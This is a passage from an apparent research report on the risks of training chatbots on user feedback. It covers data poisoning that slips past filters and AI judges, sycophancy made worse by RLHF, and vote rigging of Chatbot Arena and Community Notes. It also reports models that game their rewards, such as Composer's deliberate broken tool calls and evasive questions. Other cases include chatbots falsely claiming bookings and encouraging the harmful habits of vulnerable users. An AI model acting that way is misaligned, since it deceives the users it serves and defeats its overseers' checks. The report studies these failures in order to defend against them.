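Smaller attacks are probably more realistic, and the penalty can do more harm than good against them. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples from three datasets, including HH-RLHF. Removal with the penalty beat ordinary training on all three when 20 or 30 percent of the labels were flipped. With 5 percent flipped, it did worse on all three, ending up at least twice as far from the clean system as ordinary training did.

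This measure averages over many replies, so it is poor at detecting narrow attacks. A backdoor that alters answers about one obscure company would hardly change the average, and a defence that does well on this test might not affect the backdoor.

The tests also used fixed features from a small language model, and no chatbot wrote new answers. In a preliminary test on a tiny neural network, removal with the penalty again did better than the penalty alone, by about 19 percent. The guarantee no longer applies in that setting, partly because the scores the operator calculates at the start become outdated during training.

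Operators that train continuously also face attackers who adjust to what they see. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees for this situation and applies them to a reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and correctness. That model is very simple and calculates the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features.

### Poison that looks harmless

Filters can find almost nothing suspicious in some poisoned training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed an AI model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or in which an AI judge detected any sympathy for it. The remaining answers looked like training data for a concise chatbot. For example, the model answered a question about what an API is with "A software intermediary."

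Models trained on these answers still picked up the preference, even when a different company had developed them. The researchers asked each model 50 versions of a question about a favourite, such as its favourite country. Models trained on comparable clean data almost never named the target.

The attack survived 11 defences, including a baseline that removed a random tenth of the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after three of these defences. The researchers had told the AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what the target was.

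| Target | Random removal | Informed AI judge | Another model rewrites every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Neither the AI judges nor filters that looked for unusual word frequencies caught more than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, and both flagged clean data about as often. The judges did catch every planted example in several more conventional poisoned datasets. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, which a real operator would not have, stopped the attack for Stalin on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, but not for the other three targets.

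Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean ones, the attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not their number. A chatbot user who submits a few corrections is therefore unlikely to succeed. A contractor who supplies a whole batch of example answers, or someone who publishes a dataset that companies download, would have a better chance.

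Draganov and colleagues did not test ratings either. A person who only votes could still favour answers with a particular slant, and many such votes might add up to a hidden preference. The researchers also didn't test whether human reviewers could spot patterns that the AI judges missed.

### Safeguards around training

Operators can also limit how much feedback one account contributes, wait before using new feedback, test the trained model, release it gradually and keep earlier versions in case they need to go back to them. The experiments above included tests of the trained model but did not measure how well the other safeguards work against malicious feedback, so the case for those rests mainly on reasoning and on experience with other kinds of failure.

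Capping the number of votes counted from each account makes an attack more work. If an attack needs 200 votes on one subject and the operator counts at most five per account, the attacker needs 40 accounts. This stops a single annoyed customer, but not someone who can easily open many accounts. Unlike a filter, a cap doesn't require the operator to judge anyone's honesty, and an honest person who rates hundreds of answers loses only their extra votes.

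Waiting a week before training on new feedback gives the operator time to notice patterns. Thirty accounts praising the same unknown company may not stand out on any one day, but 200 over a week might. The delay also slows real corrections. An operator could use urgent ones, such as a warning about a dangerous drug dose, as soon as an expert has checked them, and hold all other feedback for the full week.

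Ju and colleagues suggest that committed users could help deal with trolls, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandals. They did not test this, and it would be hard to arrange for private chats, where users can't see one another's feedback.

An operator should test a trained model with questions and answers from outside the feedback, because an attacker may have corrupted any test drawn from it. The choice of questions also matters a great deal. When Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models directly about their preferences, an AI judge noticed something odd in every test of the basic attack, compared with 30 percent of tests on a clean model. A general auditing tool barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

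*Bait* (2026) proposes a test of the reward itself, for cases where a user supplies the function that scores a model's answers during training. The operator slips in some answers that it knows to be harmful and calculates

average reward of the harmful answers − average reward of the model's own answers

If the result is positive, the operator treats the reward function as harmful and changes the rewards so that the model doesn't learn from them. The same check could work on a reward model trained on public ratings. If harmful answers averaged 0.7 and ordinary ones 0.4, the reward model would clearly be favouring harmful answers. But a reward model that favours lies about one restaurant would pass unless the operator happened to include a lie about that restaurant among the test answers.

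Trusted data can also counteract bad feedback during training. Xu and colleagues' reward model recognised unsafe messages with 90.4 percent accuracy when they trained it on crowdworkers' labels, and with 87.6 percent after they added filtered user ratings. Adding existing safety datasets to these labels and ratings raised the accuracy to 98.2 percent, probably in part because one of those datasets came from the same collection as the test.

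Staged release can reveal problems that affect many people, but it may miss a rare trigger. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and the operator gives a new version to 1 percent of users for a week, which covers about 700,000 conversations. If the trigger appears in one conversation in 10 million, there is a 93 percent chance that it never appears during the trial. After full release, it would appear about once a day.

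Rollback has worked at least once, when OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, though that problem was not an attack. It is harder when nobody notices the damage for a long time. If an attack began in March and the operator discovers it in September, returning to February's version discards six months of legitimate improvements. The operator could instead retrain without the malicious ratings, but would need a record of which ratings went into each version and a way to identify all of the attacker's ratings. If the operator has already removed the link between ratings and accounts to protect users' privacy, it may have to discard everyone's feedback on the affected subject from those months.

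## Systems trained on user approval: honest feedback with harmful effects

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. As far as anyone knows, the people who had rated the chatbot were giving their honest opinions, not trying to manipulate it. But a thumbs-up records only that someone liked an answer at the time, not whether the advice was sound, whether the person later regretted taking it, or how it affected anyone else. If people like accurate answers and also like being told that they are right, training on their approval will produce more of both. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

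### How training amplifies a small preference

Suppose a chatbot flatters people in 20 percent of its answers about their business plans. Users give a thumbs-up to 60 percent of the flattering answers and 50 percent of the candid ones. The developers use the chance of a thumbs-up as the reward, r, and apply the usual penalty for moving away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. In theory, training then leads to

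new odds of flattery = old odds × e^((r_flattering − r_candid) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, from 0.25 to 1.85. The chatbot now flatters people in 65 percent of its answers, although users liked flattery only slightly more than candour. With a penalty twice as strong, the share is 40 percent.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers make up a larger share of the high-reward answers than of the starting model's answers overall. Strong training could therefore make sycophancy more common even if users disliked most sycophantic answers, as long as such answers were unusually common among the ones users liked best.

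Ratings aren't the only source of the problem. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished chatbots. They used multiple-choice questions, so they measured deference on facts rather than flattery. Every base model already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source.

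Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version abandoned right answers more often than its base model did. Some of those later versions had been trained only on example answers and not yet on preferences. The examples may have come from chatbots trained on ratings, but an operator that removed its thumbs-up button would probably still have a somewhat sycophantic chatbot.

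### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update over two days, Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, the company had decided that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's written instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the updated model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

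OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, dated May 2, OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift. It adds that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

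A new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays in place. Suppose the main reward model scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs model scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs score counts for 30 percent of the total, the candid answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gives no weights in either explanation.

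Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The model did well on the other tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on these results over the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

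OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates. In its first explanation, it had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several personalities.

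Evidence from outside the company supports part of this account. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, reports that users complained about an overly obsequious model, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the update as sycophantic. Users could see the change in behaviour but not its cause. Following OpenAI, the newsletter attributes the problem to overtraining on thumbs ratings, but it is more definite than the company was in its second explanation. The software developer Simon Willison had called the first explanation "relatively thin". His *2nd May 2025* compares the second to a good report on a service outage, which praises its candour and detail but does not verify the diagnosis.

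To check OpenAI's diagnosis, someone would have to train the same update with and without the thumbs ratings and compare the results. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either explanation. It calls the diagnosis an early assessment, which is best treated as an informed guess by the only people who had the data.

### Training Meta's chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta did make that kind of comparison. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, and tested them on live users, with at least a million messages for each version.

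Han and colleagues had first checked whether their reward model could predict hearts. They took ten successive versions of Meta's chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, and used the reward model to score each version's answers to 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts during live tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would be useful. The researchers suggest that a company could use such a score to block a release that users would like less.

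Then they trained on it:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. Users put hearts on about 1,000 of every million messages from the first version, 1,097 from the second and 1,280 from the third. The margin of error for the second version's 9.7 percent gain ranges from about 1 to 19 percent. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats messages as independent although many came from the same people.

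The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also began saying goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training therefore rewarded farewells, even though they hadn't caused the satisfaction. In one example from the third version, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot kept wishing them a good day and saying "bye". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

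Engineers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model gets a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. An unnecessary "bye" is easy to spot and fairly harmless. It is more worrying that the helpfulness score fell by 16 percent in the third version and that the heart model could hardly distinguish true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that the heart model was probably useful only for tone and style.

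They had chosen hearts partly because hearts seemed to reflect lasting satisfaction. When the share of messages with a heart on a person's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using the chatbot in the second week were 8 percent higher. But someone who already likes the product may both leave hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that a chatbot trained to earn hearts will keep people satisfied.

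### Retraining a coding model every few hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what programmers do rather than what they say they like. In each five-hour cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it.

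In an A/B test, programmers kept the new version's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version was also 10.3 percent faster, which may explain part of the drop in dissatisfaction. The authors work for Cursor and publish no sample sizes or margins of error.

Composer uses tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. At first, the company discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and a discarded example counts as 0. On a task with a 30 percent chance of success, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so a broken call scores better. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe these calls as deliberate, though training only had to make them more probable. The incentive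 disappeared once the company counted broken calls as failures.

The second problem was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Some questions are useful, so no single one would have looked suspicious, but the share of responses with edits kept falling. The company noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

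### Simulated users who are easy to manipulate

Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot on real people to see whether it learns to exploit them, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used AI models to play the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and had the simulated users talk to it and score its answers from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these conversations with KTO, the method from the experiment on the invented animal, and repeated the cycle until the scores stopped rising.

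They tried four settings:

- People with an addiction or another harmful habit talked to a chatbot therapist and liked hearing that they should carry on.
- People asked for a hotel room or a flight, but the booking system always failed and they couldn't see the error.
- People were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling, and the chatbot's advice could influence what they did.
- People asked political questions that gave away their own opinions.

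Harmful behaviour appeared in all four within a few rounds of training. The therapist encouraged addictions and thefts. The booking assistant claimed to have made reservations that didn't exist. The researchers got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, most real people would probably not reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users vulnerable. Even when only 2 percent were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At first, the vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the therapist. In another version, half the users were vulnerable, and when the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour, the chatbot learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue. When the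 profiles didn't differ at all, it used clues from the conversation to tell the groups apart, though less accurately, and behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Even when all the simulated users were vulnerable, scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same. When 2 percent were vulnerable, the trained therapist model scored no worse than the original. The change resembles a backdoor, except that no attacker planted it and the trigger is a type of user rather than a secret word.

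The simulation can't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and acknowledge that some are unrealistic, such as a booking system that always fails. An AI model playing a vulnerable person may also behave more consistently than any real one, which would make the pattern easier to learn. The experiment does show that ordinary training on thumbs ratings can teach a model to find and exploit such a group if one exists. Two percent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 10 million.

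### When another AI model vetoes the training data

An outside reader can easily tell that a therapist shouldn't recommend drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove those it judged harmful before training. They tried a simple instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do.

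The vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked well everywhere. In the booking setting, they stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll gives the example of someone who wanted tickets to an international film festival. The chatbot warned that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested starting with something shorter. The person never found out that the booking had failed, and the chatbot hadn't told a lie that the judge could catch. The judge had even been told that users couldn't see errors and that hiding one was deceptive.

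In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still became harmful. Williams and colleagues found that it could learn harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained. If the highest-rated remaining answers are those closest to the judge's limit, each round of training can push the chatbot further toward that limit.

Adding conventional safety examples did little better, even when they made up to 75 percent of the training data. They improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests without doing much to reduce its harmful advice in therapy, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem. Carroll compares such repairs to a game of whack-a-mole, because removing one form of manipulation leaves the reward for manipulating users in place. Someone in his audience asked whether developers could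 identify vulnerable users and leave out their feedback, which would at least require the company to keep a record of who is most easily influenced. Carroll found the idea interesting but had no answer yet.

### How real people rate sycophantic answers

The simulated users rewarded flattery because the researchers had told them to. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested real people. They first compared 11 chatbots with human advisers and found that the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. When Reddit readers had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the writer about half the time. One writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. Readers said to take it home, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

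Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the most realistic one in an earlier version of the paper. They randomly assigned 800 people to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot and asked them to discuss with it, over eight rounds, a real conflict from their own lives in which they might have been at fault. People who got the sycophantic chatbot were afterwards about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

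Each participant talked to only one chatbot, so none of them compared flattery with candour and chose flattery. The experiment also measured only whether they intended to make amends, not whether they did. Willingness to apologise isn't always a virtue, though the researchers had asked for cases in which the participant might be to blame. Still, because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, the same answers account for both the higher ratings and the lower willingness to make amends. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would be training it to give answers with that harmful effect.

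Making the chatbot sound less gushing would not be enough. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, neither a neutral tone nor a label identifying the advice as coming from an AI reduced the effect. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* quotes Lee's comments to reporters that what matters is what the chatbot tells people about their actions. An operator whose chatbot began to sound more neutral might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

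### Do real users expose bad behaviour?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier when a company trains a model on live use, but harder for the model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each hack works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

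This is partly true. A simulated programmer may accept code that a real one would reject after running it once. Users also noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's own tests had missed it.

But the argument works best where users can soon check the result themselves, as programmers can when they run code. Someone whose chatbot has taken their side in a quarrel has no similar test, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, such people gave higher ratings. The traveller whose hotel room doesn't exist will find out only after clicking the thumbs-up. And when a system harms 2 percent of its users, the other 98 percent have no harm to report.

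Even at Cursor, it was the company's monitoring that caught the needless questions. In the GPT-4o case, the users in the A/B test were real too, and OpenAI went ahead because they approved. Real users are thus an excellent source of complaints, provided that someone reads the complaints instead of just averaging them into a score. Cursor's argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, which was false in all of these cases.

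### Alternatives to instant approval

An operator can ask for ratings after users have seen the outcome. Suppose users rate a false booking confirmation 9 out of 10 immediately but 1 on the day of the trip, while they rate an honest error message 4 immediately and 7 later. Training on the later ratings favours honesty. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows the same reasoning.

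Asking for feedback later helps only if people learn something in the meantime. A man whose chatbot told him he needn't apologise to his sister may be just as sure of it a month later, and his sister can't rate the answer. Fewer people will reply to a later question, and those who have stopped using the product are the hardest to reach. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual answers. Williams and colleagues raise a concern from earlier research that a system rewarded over a longer period has more opportunity to change what the person wants. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to test this properly.

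Outcome measures don't require asking users for an opinion. A program can check whether the hotel has the reservation. Cursor counts the edits that stay in the code. This is a weaker measure, since people may keep bad code because they haven't read it, but flattery alone won't raise the count much. For personal advice, good outcomes are hard to define, and companies may be tempted to count how many people return. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this would reward sycophancy, because people wanted to go back to the chatbot that had sided with them. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist not involved in that work, told KIOS in *AI's a suck up* (2026) that both chatbots and social media "drive engagement by creating addictive, personalized feedback loops".

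The third option is to keep approval as one signal among several. Meta did this with a weighted sum, and its middle setting gave modest gains with modest downsides. In a weighted sum, however, enough approval can make up for any shortcoming. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is already high, though they didn't test this. In the earlier example, where the main reward model scored the two answers 0.8 and 0.6, a minimum of 0.7 would rule out the flattering answer however many people liked it. A minimum still depends on an accurate score, and the vetoes failed because the judge misjudged subtle cases.

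*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes limiting sycophancy directly. Its method selects the system closest to what ordinary training would produce, among those no more sycophantic than the starting model. This prevents ratings from increasing sycophancy. However, it doesn't remove the starting model's existing deference, which Yao and colleagues found in every base model they tested, and it requires developers to measure sycophancy accurately.

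Where a program or a later event can show whether an answer was right, an outcome measure is the safest choice. For advice, taste and companionship, the most defensible approach seems to be to give approval a low weight, set a firm minimum for other qualities, and run tests that play no part in training. Those tests have to measure results for separate groups of users as well as the average. If a chatbot endorsed harmful plans in 60 percent of its conversations with a vulnerable 2 percent of users, and in 1 percent of its conversations with everyone else, the overall rate would be only 2.2 percent. An operator could find the difference by testing the same request with many different user profiles, but only if the profiles varied the relevant trait, and most people would probably not think to vary one that seems irrelevant, such as a favourite colour.

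## Manipulation of open voting and public input

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, saying it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours, some users had worked together to make it post racist and sexual abuse. Microsoft withdrew Tay about 16 hours after its release.

Some of the abuse came from users who wrote "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever they typed next and required no learning. Tay also made offensive remarks that nobody had dictated. Many accounts assume that it had trained itself on users' messages, but Microsoft never published enough detail to confirm this. Peter Lee, a vice president of the company, apologised two days after the launch and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which he did not describe. Tay may have updated its model during conversations, stored phrases for later, or drawn on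 the public data that Microsoft had used to build it. The episode shows that a coordinated group can quickly exploit a public chatbot, but it is weak evidence about training on feedback.

Systems that count votes are easier to study, because some operators publish their rules and data.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a question, get answers from two unnamed chatbots, and pick the better answer or declare a tie. The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) reports that the site had collected over two million votes by October 2024. Companies advertise a high rank, and researchers check automated tests such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard by how closely they match the Arena's ranking, so a distorted ranking can distort other measurements too.

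Like reward models, the site uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it scores each chatbot instead of each answer, and then ranks the chatbots by score. The site can compare two chatbots that were never matched against each other, because the formula accounts for how strong each one's opponents were.

Chatbots ranked next to each other often have nearly equal scores, so a small number of votes can reverse their order. Suppose chatbots A and B have each been in 10,000 votes against the same opponents, and A has won 5,050 and B 5,000. An attacker can put B ahead by giving it 102 extra wins, even if the site holds millions of votes on other chatbots.

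### Random, hostile and arbitrary votes

Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 published votes on 64 chatbots, treated them as correct, and changed some of them. In one test, they replaced votes with random choices, like those a bored visitor might make. In another, an attacker voted for one chatbot. The table shows how three chatbots' ranks changed when 10 percent of the votes were bad.

| Chatbot | Original rank | With random votes | With hostile votes |
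|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved two of the three chatbots five places, in opposite directions, while hostile votes raised all three. Smaller shares of these votes had less consistent effects. With 1 percent hostile votes, Llama-2-7b-chat fell two places even though the attacker was supporting it.

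Ten percent is a lot to assume, since it would be 5,500 votes in this dataset and about 200,000 of the votes collected across the whole site. Zhao and colleagues defend the figure for hostile votes by pointing out that the Arena shows new chatbots more often, so a company could concentrate its votes around a launch. They say nobody knows what share of visitors vote carelessly.

An attacker also has to work out which chatbot wrote an unnamed answer. A company can recognise its own chatbot's answers by checking how often each token is one the chatbot was likely to write, given the tokens before it. This way, Zhao and colleagues recognised 91 to 100 percent of the target's answers and correctly rejected 87 to 90 percent of other answers. These errors are a problem when the target seldom appears. If it takes part in 20 of 1,000 comparisons, the attacker spots it in about 18 of them but also wrongly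 recognises it in about 200 of the others, and so casts most votes for the wrong chatbots. A company could make fewer mistakes by giving its chatbot a watermark, a hidden pattern in its choice of words.

To test the live site's defences, Zhao and colleagues had a program submit 100 questions on October 13, 2024, and vote on the answers. The program got past bot checks from Cloudflare and Google. It voted for a tie every time to avoid favouring any chatbot. The site's operator may have discarded the votes later, since it also compared each visitor's votes with past patterns and limited the number of votes per day from each internet address. A fifth of the answers came from two Yi-Lightning models that their developer released two days later, so a company that attacked just before launching its own chatbot would probably be shown that chatbot's answers often.

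Checking whether voters agree would catch few of these votes. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, but their agreement (kappa) never exceeded 0.27 and was sometimes below zero. An attacker could ask only questions like these, so that no single vote would look wrong.

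Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each visitor's overall ranking of chatbots with other people's, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which chatbots are better. This comparison requires many votes from each visitor. They also suggest asking people to explain their votes, which might make careless visitors think or abstain but would hinder attackers less, since an attacker could have a chatbot write the explanations.

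### Changing a rank with hundreds of votes

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested more efficient attacks on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 chatbots. An attacker who votes only when the target, the chatbot being promoted, appears wastes most comparisons. Voting in all of them works better because the scores depend on each other. The target benefits when the chatbot just above it loses, and also when a chatbot it has already beaten wins, because that makes the target's earlier win worth more. A few hundred new votes cast this way were enough to improve a chatbot's rank. The paper also tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

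Arena staff helped write another study that appeared the same month, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). It reported identifying the chatbot behind an answer with over 95 percent accuracy, and estimated that changing the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes. The site already limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and it was adding logins. Logins let the operator cap votes from each account as well as from each internet address, which an attacker can easily change. According to the study, the defences should make attacks substantially more expensive. The hostile votes in both papers were simulated, so neither paper can show how often anyone has rigged the real ranking.

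### Agreement across viewpoints in Community Notes

A simple majority vote lets the largest group win, including a group of fake accounts. X's Community Notes tries to prevent this by publishing a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. As *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) sets out, the algorithm predicts rater u's rating of note n as

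r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generous the rater is. The viewpoint term, f_u × f_n, is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note effect, i_n, is the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain. The algorithm estimates all these numbers, including the viewpoints, from the ratings alone by minimising the prediction errors, with a penalty on large values. A note normally needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear on the post.

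Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and ten have a viewpoint of +1, and all are equally generous. Let μ be 0.17, the value that the algorithm inferred from X's full data. If we ignore the penalty, the ratings of two notes give these results:

| | Helpful ratings | Approval from the 90 | Approval from the ten | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 100 | 100% | 0% | 0.33 | −0.5 |
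| Note B | 80 of 100 | 80% | 80% | 0.63 | 0 |

In this example, i_n is the average of the two groups' approval rates minus 0.17. X would publish note B but not note A, although more people found A helpful.

If an attacker added a thousand accounts to the larger group, note A would still fail. But it would pass with just two added to the smaller group, which would raise that group's approval to 2 in 12 and i_n to 0.41. To get accounts into that group, the attacker would first have them rate other notes the way its members do. Fourteen hostile accounts in the smaller group could also stop note B, whereas stopping it would take 41 if X only required approval from 57 percent of all raters. Requiring agreement between the groups therefore protects against a large faction, but gives a lot of power to accounts in whichever group has fewer raters.

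*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* tested the algorithm on simulated raters and notes, modelled on X's published data from June 2025, which contained 133 million ratings by 1.15 million people. The researchers decided which simulated notes were helpful, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. The algorithm held back many helpful notes, especially when raters favoured their own side. A minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could also suppress helpful notes of their choice.

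X excludes people whose ratings often conflict with the algorithm's decisions. Like the user-level filters tested on trolls, this is a weak defence against someone who rates most notes honestly and lies about a few. It may also exclude honest people who often disagree with the outcome. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists other defences X uses, such as looking for groups of accounts that rate the same notes together and collecting more ratings before settling the status of a provisionally helpful note. It analyses the core algorithm without these defences, so an attack that works on the algorithm alone might fail on X.

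A single viewpoint scale can also miss interests shared by raters on both sides. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), X chose one dimension to avoid overfitting when it had few contributors. If that dimension mostly captures left and right in politics, investors in a dubious cryptocurrency may come from both sides. If they all mark a critical note unhelpful, the algorithm will treat their shared financial interest as agreement between opponents. More dimensions might separate these investors from other raters, but would take more data to estimate.

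According to Fan and colleagues, Weibo reviews proposed annotations itself instead of using this kind of vote, and since May 2025 it has paid between 5 and 50 yuan for eligible ones that it approves. This leaves fake raters with no votes to cast, but users have to trust the company's judgement.

### When a machine answers for a person

The attacks on Chatbot Arena and Community Notes need extra accounts or coordinated people, but a real person with a single account may also submit a machine's answers instead of their own. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 percent used a chatbot. The sample was small, and chatbots are unusually good at summaries, but an annotator paid to compare two answers could just as easily ask a chatbot which is better. The developer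 would then receive the chatbot's preferences instead of the human ones it paid for. If several annotators used the same chatbot, they would agree with each other and earn high reliability scores.

Attention checks no longer reliably separate people from machines. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that answers online surveys while keeping up an invented identity. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), he reports that it passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. He also calculated that adding 10 to 52 fake responses to each of seven national polls taken before the 2024 American presidential election would have changed which candidate was ahead. So few would have been enough only because the polls were close.

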